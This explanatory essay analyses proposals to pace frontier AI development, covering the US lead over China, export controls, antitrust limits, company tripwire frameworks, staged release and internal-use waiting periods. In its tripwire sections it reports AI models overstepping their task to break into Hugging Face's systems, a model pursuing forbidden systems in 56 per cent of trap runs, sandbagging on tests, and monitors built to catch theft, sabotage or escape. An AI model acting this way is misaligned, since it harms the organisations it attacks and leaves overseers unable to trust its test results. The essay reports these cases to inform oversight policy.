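If distillation stopped, the lead would depend largely on compute, so proposals for slowing alone usually include keeping advanced chips from China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to cooperate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so the controls also serve its commercial interest. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want a longer lead partly to allow more time to manage risks and partly to strengthen America's position in negotiations.

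Under US export controls, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but until recently they could rent them in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. According to IFP figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has required a licence for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

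Early signs from unnamed sources suggest that the pressure is working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai has missed the planned November release of its next flagship, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If these reports are right, the forward-looking gap is already longer than the test results indicate.

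The controls also give China a stronger reason to replace American chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, controls that lengthen the American lead now will do less to support a slowdown that begins a few years later.

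A longer lead improves safety only if the leading country eventually uses it to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could relax. They gave no clear answer, but implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian points out that one obvious way to enlarge the lead is to speed up American AI development, including through recursive self-improvement, which is what pacing is meant to restrain.

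### Can a leader slow down and widen its lead?

ChinaTalk's article examines two kinds of American policy. The first restricts what developers can use, for example by limiting their compute or the automation of AI research. The article concludes that such limits would reduce the lead by a good part but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute. Losing half the compute would therefore reduce the lead by much less than half.

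The table shows the American lead in months, using the IFP's figures, which make each doubling of compute worth 3.25 months. Nobody knows how the benefit of following changes with the compute gap, so the last two columns use two different assumptions: that following always halves the gap, or that it always makes up six and a half months.

| Scenario | China cannot follow | Following halves the gap | Following wins back 6.5 months |
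|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as it is now | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| American developers give up half their compute | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| American developers give up three quarters | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| China loses all rented and smuggled chips | 15.8 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| China loses those chips and American developers give up half | 12.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

If American developers gave up half their compute, they would lose two or three months of lead, and ChinaTalk's conclusion holds. If they gave up three quarters, they could lose the whole lead. In the last row the lead hardly changes, because the Chinese loss almost cancels the American one. If American developers gave up less than that, the lead would be wider than it is today, but narrower than if the United States had enforced the controls without slowing. China can lose its rented chips only once, so a second year of slowing would reduce the remaining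 lead. The calculation assumes that the leading Chinese developers depend on rented and smuggled chips as much as the country as a whole does. That understates Moonshot's dependence and probably overstates that of some others.

The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate, since there is no comparable past trend. Epoch's article predicts that leading companies will increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stays the same. A leader that gave up this advantage might lose more than the table suggests. Its rivals are also trying to use AI to speed up their research. The Chinese developer MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

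The second policy lets developers keep building but makes them hold each new model longer before release. If the extra delay is six months, Chinese developers would distil from models that are six months older and could lose about six months of progress. The gap between the two countries' public models would look much the same, while the gap between China's best models and those inside American companies could grow by up to six months. ChinaTalk is more cautious, expecting a delay to sustain this gap and perhaps widen it.

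Delayed release is therefore the only policy here that lets the leader slow the follower through its own restraint. It does not slow the growth of capabilities or address accidents inside companies, such as OpenAI's in July.

### Anthropic's six weeks

A company has less room than a country to slow down alone, because its American rivals are closer behind. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks is the clearest recent case. The best outside evidence for the delay is still the company's share filing, which also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with could check the dates and how the company used the time, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

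Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay.

A six-week delay at one company probably does little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because its rivals keep training. The extra time may matter more for security, since the theft of Anthropic's weights would immediately erase the US lead over China.

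Amodei wants Anthropic to stay in front because, he argues, a company with good safety practices pushes its competitors to improve theirs, and does so more strongly if it leads. He concedes in a footnote that the effect also works from behind. The blogger Zvi uses this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to argue that if a company can set an example from second place, staying in front does more to speed up the race than to make it safer.

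### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could avoid falling behind one another by slowing down together, but American competition law makes this legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits, and judge others by their effects on competition. A pact to train smaller models or release them later could look like a limit on output.

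The companies could not rely on safety as an antitrust defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Even a company with a good chance of winning has reason to avoid a court case, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses and executives can go to prison for the most serious violations.

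Each company may still decide on its own to slow down, and competitors may lobby the government together and share information about attackers. The Fudan article notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation, which does not require any of them to sell less. A joint slowdown needs either an exemption from Congress or a law that imposes the same limits on everyone, since a company that obeys such a law has made no agreement with its rivals. An exemption would not slow competitors in China.

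### What the leader gives up

Opponents of slowing first argue that it postpones AI's benefits. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it by eighteen months also delays new treatments, and some patients will die waiting. The guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how such a pause could affect cancer cures. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan list new cures and abundant robotic labour among the possible gains from AI, and are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm.

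One proposal is for companies to slow down by redirecting resources if automated research passes a danger threshold. They would move effort from the riskiest work to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Spreading those benefits could bring some gains forward, because hospitals and firms do not yet use much of what current models can do, but it would not provide treatments that only a more capable model would discover.

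Slowing also reduces the revenue that pays for compute. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic may give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue through its measures against distillation. If its compute fell by 7 per cent as a result, the lead would shrink by about ten days, based on the IFP's figures. Keeping the newest models off the market for months would cost far more, because customers pay most for the best model available.

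If American developers slowed down, American companies could switch to Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that they already use these models widely because they are cheap and perform nearly as well as frontier models. But ChinaTalk argues that revenue lost by American developers would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Much of it probably would not, since most of the best Chinese models are free to download, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if Chinese developers earned little, China could still gain users and influence over the software that American firms depend on.

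## Can tripwires decide when to stop?

A tripwire is a test result or event, fixed in advance, that triggers a set response such as a stop. It partly answers the complaint that a leader gives up too much by slowing, because developers carry on at full speed until the danger appears. People who think the danger is imaginary can sign too, since they expect the wire never to trip. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that its models will trip the wire, and believes that the resulting halt would lose it twelve months of lead. By signing, it loses 1.2 months on average, a tenth of what it would lose by halting today. But if the wire does trip, it loses the whole twelve months, just when its AI has become more valuable than ever.

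### The parts of an if-then rule

Since 2023, AI companies have published tripwires, rules for what they will do if a model becomes able to do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

1. The company picks a capability that could cause severe harm. For OpenAI this means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
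2. It finds a test to stand in for the capability, because nobody can learn whether a model could take down a power grid by letting it try. OpenAI starts with automated tests and calls in experts when it needs more evidence.
3. It sets a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.
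4. It leaves a safety margin, so that the alarm goes off before the model is dangerous. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do in the real world.
5. It fixes the response. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.
6. It gives someone the power to enforce the rule. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Nobody outside the company has a vote.

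Anthropic's first safety policy aimed for a sixfold buffer between the model it tested and the dangerous level, measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more chips. The company also tested at every fourfold increase, so a model safely below the line at one test should not have crossed it before the next. How long the buffer lasts depends on the speed of progress. If compute triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold and a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At double that speed, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the buffer lasts five months. At five times normal speed, it lasts two. A fixed buffer therefore gives the least warning when AI is speeding up AI research. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company removed the buffer in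 October 2024 because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of that policy in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last, and committed the company to having the right level in place before its models needed it. The system, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

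The policy had one clear success. In May 2025 Anthropic's testers found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, and the company switched on its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop those filters. But it had recently loosened the rules. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the level below, and days before the release it stopped requiring its third-level security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the broken promise about tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company pointed out that it still defined the next level's capability thresholds.

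On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government had prioritised competitiveness instead. Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to build. The highest security standard, meant to stop the best state hackers, would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that admitting the problem was better than defining the later levels loosely enough to comply easily.

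Rivalry was another reason. Anthropic now holds that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. One executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. This is the logic of the trust dilemma. But American developers are rarely far enough apart for the first promise to apply, and a single careless or secretive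 competitor, perhaps in China, releases the company from the second.

Anthropic can also choose to wait in other cases, as it did in November when it delayed pretraining without asking rivals to follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concludes that it rests on trust in the company. Governments that distrust each other could not model a treaty on such a plan.

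### What happened at OpenAI's Critical line

When OpenAI wrote its framework in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to revise the rules before it had one. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work.

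OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It moved risky work into isolated environments and stopped many tasks until it could move them too. It expanded the software that monitors models for signs of theft, sabotage or escape, which uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors. This software also serves as a tripwire, and a much faster one than the framework. If it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

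OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that its model Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also saw it break out of a hardened web browser and take control of the host computer.

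Whether the tripwire caused the slowdown is debatable. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, but OpenAI cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing. The large training run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that the threshold had been crossed. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges when it has done so. The rule made OpenAI strengthen its safeguards and delayed it by some weeks, but OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* describes as its first model at the Critical level.

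In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, published strong evidence that OpenAI had rated the model correctly. AISI reported that in April Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The testers planted no route through the network. They told each model only to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to log in.

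Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models did original research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools.

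The conditions helped the models, because the testers had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, no human defenders were watching, and a router error let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute still considered the results to support the Critical rating. OpenAI's case for release therefore rests on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer, leaving the filters and monitors behind it to catch the rest.

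OpenAI's framework also has a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Two companies with this clause could not drive down each other's safeguards, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. A third company without such a clause could still lower the standard for both. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its September announcement, which relied on the quality of its own safeguards.

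### When AI does the research

Anthropic tracks automated AI research especially closely because it could quickly bring on every other danger. Its models cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI capabilities start advancing twice as fast, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a research agent that outperforms humans, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

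The fullest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. The main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's scores on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. The estimate is just below Anthropic's threshold, and the interval extends well above it. Even the top of the interval is well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

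In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was less certain. It acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra judged that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

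Even if Anthropic agreed, it would have to stop only if it had a clear lead or strong evidence that its rivals were being careful. Crossing the line would make its models "highly capable" under its policy, and the two promises that would then apply depend on competitors.

Under the Institute for Progress proposal, companies would redirect effort into safer work once automated research crossed a danger threshold, and the decision would no longer be theirs. Fist and colleagues want the thresholds set before anyone needs them. They add that any policy should have few downsides if automated research turns out to be harmless, and should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. Government would need information that companies now disclose only voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic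 risks from models that companies use internally, and would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These reports would help an American regulator see a threshold coming, but would give Beijing no information.

### How a tripwire can fail

A test can miss the danger. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July did so before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. The Critical threshold concerns how well a model can hack, but these models were below it and caused harm by going beyond their task. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability have begun to saturate, so stronger models no longer score higher. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

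A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it deliberately scores low, which researchers call sandbagging, it does not set off the tripwire. OpenAI's remedy is to draw out the model's full ability or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper estimate. Tests of good behaviour have the same weakness. When OpenAI set traps modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. That result shows a large improvement if Astra took the situation as real, but is much less informative if it did not. Anthropic concedes in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

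The company that would have to stop usually writes the definition of the tripwire, and can change it. Anthropic introduced its threshold for automated research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised it again in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI makes research dramatically faster but other sources of progress dry up and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic's reason was that the trend might simply continue. The argument is reasonable, but METR thought the threshold might already have been crossed by a date one week after the change took effect. Anthropic had earlier downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it led only to more testing. Companies usually revise a threshold as their models approach it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the company learned that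 the old threshold was in the wrong place or just found it inconvenient.

Parties are likely to disagree over whether a model has crossed a line even when they share evidence, as METR and Anthropic did. One way around this is to act when a crossing can't be ruled out. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was sure, and Anthropic took the same approach to biological weapons in 2025. METR's figures would have triggered Anthropic's rule for automated research if the rule applied whenever the top of the confidence interval reached two, but not if it used the central estimate. Acting on doubt causes more false alarms. Rival governments would also argue over whose doubts count, since each could gain by doubting the other's models.

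An accurate warning can come too late. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and its verdict on the July models appeared on 5 November. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more models. thezvi reports that after reading METR's findings, the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. A government that had based its tripwires on the old forecast would have lost most of its planned time to prepare.

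### Warning signs shared by Washington and Beijing

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Harvard Kennedy School fellow Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments should agree in advance on when to slow down. In her view, this would require a shared wish to avoid catastrophe but not shared values. Her warning signs include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp gains in biological or hacking ability, unusual increases in computing, and practices that make it harder for humans to see AI work. If the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified steps before the dangerous capability arrived. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying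 is in each side's interest.

Her proposal has an important advantage over company frameworks, because neither government could rewrite the list without the other noticing. But most of the signs are hard to see from outside. A jump in computing may show up in electricity use or chip purchases, but it could come from serving more customers. The other signs appear mainly in company records. METR saw such records only because Anthropic let it, and Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A Chinese inspector would want the same details of the speed-up that Anthropic withheld. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that those details would give others a roadmap for going faster.

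The two governments would also have to agree on who stops when a tripwire is crossed. If American models are about seven months ahead, they will usually cross it first. If each country stops only when its own models reach the line, China can use the American halt to catch up. If both stop when either one reaches it, China stays about seven months behind. Washington has reason to prefer the joint stop and Beijing the separate ones, so agreeing on a list of warning signs would not settle the dispute over relative position. The thresholds would also need to leave enough time to respond if a country secretly continued past them.

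Shared warning signs would be easier to use if some were events instead of test scores. A model that escapes its developer's control and attacks another company leaves a victim who can report it, as Hugging Face did. Neither government would need access to the other's laboratories to learn of the attack. The July break-in also made OpenAI pause research immediately, before it had concluded that any of its models might be Critical. But such an event is a late warning, since some harm has already happened, and an accident that stays inside one company could still go unreported. Events would suit a rule that requires stopping to investigate, while test scores, which can give earlier notice, could trigger extra inspections.

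## Can models be held back in stages?

Staged release is a milder response to a tripwire than a halt. In its full form, the developer's own staff use the model first, followed by government testers, selected customers, and then anyone with an account. Finally, the developer may publish the weights.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What remains if the developer withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own AI agents | Code, research results and any later model it helped to build |
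| Government testing | Official evaluators | What the testers learned |
| Selected users | Vetted companies and agencies | Security flaws they found and answers they saved |
| General access | Anyone with an account | The same on a much larger scale, including answers that rivals collected for distillation |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Working copies of the whole model |

A developer can at least partly reverse the first four steps by cutting off access to the model, but it cannot reverse the fifth, publishing the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls then help only at the right chokepoints. Users can remove the safeguards with a little further training, and the developer cannot patch the copies or see how people use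 them.

A company can also hold back some of a model's abilities while releasing the rest. In June 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for selected users and released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of the same model. Fable 5 came with safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one, so it also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help it trace attacks.

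### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers of these models could give the government access to them for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who would get them next.

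The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a model could stay off the public market for much longer. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen, or do most of an AI company's research, would not qualify on those grounds.

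Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit applies only to that section, and the Commerce Department used one of the government's other powers ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

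Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government published no evidence of the danger, so outsiders must rely mainly on the account of Anthropic, which was defending its product.

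The legal basis was new. Commerce relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would grant the power that Commerce assumed in the letter, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to have the order struck down. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

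Commerce relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners that wanted Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls on 30 June, DW reported, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

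On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. A company that had watched Anthropic lose its main product overnight would hardly treat the next request as optional. OpenAI did agree to wait, and no statute would have punished a refusal. But those facts are a weak defence for the administration while the June letter remains a precedent, because the government has shown that it can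 find a legal basis after the fact.

The framework was ready in early August, but the administration was still keeping it secret on 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch, and to any plan for joint testing between countries.

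### China's checks before launch

China's system is older, compulsory and set out in published law. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launching a service that could sway public opinion. The assessment mostly covers content. China's 2024 technical standard for it lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns material that violates "core socialist values".

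China's measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it for its own research without filing anything. No outside evaluator has a continuing role while the model is in development. The American framework has the same gap in practice, because a developer that never plans a release has no 30-day pre-release period to offer.

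Neither system gives the other government much reassurance. Beijing cannot see the NSA's threshold or learn whether a model passed it. Washington can read the Chinese rules, but a model that gives politically acceptable answers may still be very good at hacking. American officials also have little control over Chinese releases. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open, so the American scheme does not cover their open release, the one stage that cannot be reversed.

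### Why holding back a release need not slow progress

A developer can keep using a model that it withholds from the public. In September, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, backed Amodei's call to slow down. He thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

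The effect depends on how much of the research AI can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was much weaker at choosing which problems to work on. A company in that position gains a great deal from using its newest model internally, though people still set the direction. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models on 29 November.

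Delaying a release can speed up research a little, because the chips that would have served customers are free for experiments. But the lost revenue leaves the developer with fewer chips later.

Internal use is also risky, because a model with access to a company's code and security systems can do damage long before any customer sees it, as OpenAI's research system did in July. Anthropic has begun to stage internal deployment as well. Amodei wrote that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

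### Waiting periods on internal use

Anthropic goes further by making its capabilities researchers wait 14 days to use a newly finished model, while safety and security teams can use it immediately. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Constantin notes that the rule came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which METR had suspected it of crossing in July.

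Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would likewise stop developers from using a new model to help train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a far stricter limit. The group's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. It also favors a long wait because this postpones the moment when an AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit its own goals.

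A simple calculation shows how much these waits might slow research. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 90 days, and each one lets its researchers work 20 per cent faster than the last. Four such steps double their speed in a year, close to the change METR measured at Anthropic. During a wait, researchers use the older model and work at 1/1.2 of the speed the new one would allow, so they lose the equivalent of a sixth of the wait. The last column repeats the calculation for a future in which each model doubles research speed.

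| Wait before use in capabilities research | Days lost in every 90, if each model adds 20 per cent | Days lost in every 90, if each model doubles speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 2.3 | 7 |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 10 | 30 |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 15 | 45 |
| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 38 | 79 |

These calculations leave out two effects. Slower research also delays the next model, which adds to the loss. But research depends on chips too, and a wait does not reduce their number, so progress would slow by less than the researchers do. Even so, Anthropic's 14-day wait probably sets it back very little at present. The same wait would set it back more as AI took over more of the research, which is when supporters most want to slow development.

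The time is also useful for testing, but two weeks is short. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, so of these proposals only the nine-month rule, or a wait near the top of Amodei's range, would have been long enough for it.

A wait is hard to enforce. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as exempt safety work. This is a good objection because much research improves both safety and capabilities. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can make that model safer and also provide the training signal for a stronger one. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check computer logs to see which model the researchers used, but they would have to judge what the work was for. Banning all internal use would be easier to check, but it would stop safety researchers from studying the model that most needs study.

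The start date is open to dispute too. A developer could use an unfinished version of a model for research during its final training, unless the rule covered such versions. If the developer sold the model during the wait, a competitor could use it to write research code. A law would need to close both gaps. Amodei's wider plan might help, since he wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally.

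### Secrecy, favouritism and capture

Governments have a reason to keep tests secret. If they published a set of hacking problems, the problems would soon appear in training data and might teach people how to attack. The Atlantic Council's article accepts secrecy for technical details but argues that the criteria should be public, because companies cannot plan around a standard they cannot see. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns against relying on any single trigger, public or secret. A limit on training compute, for example, misses improvements that a developer makes with little extra compute after the main run.

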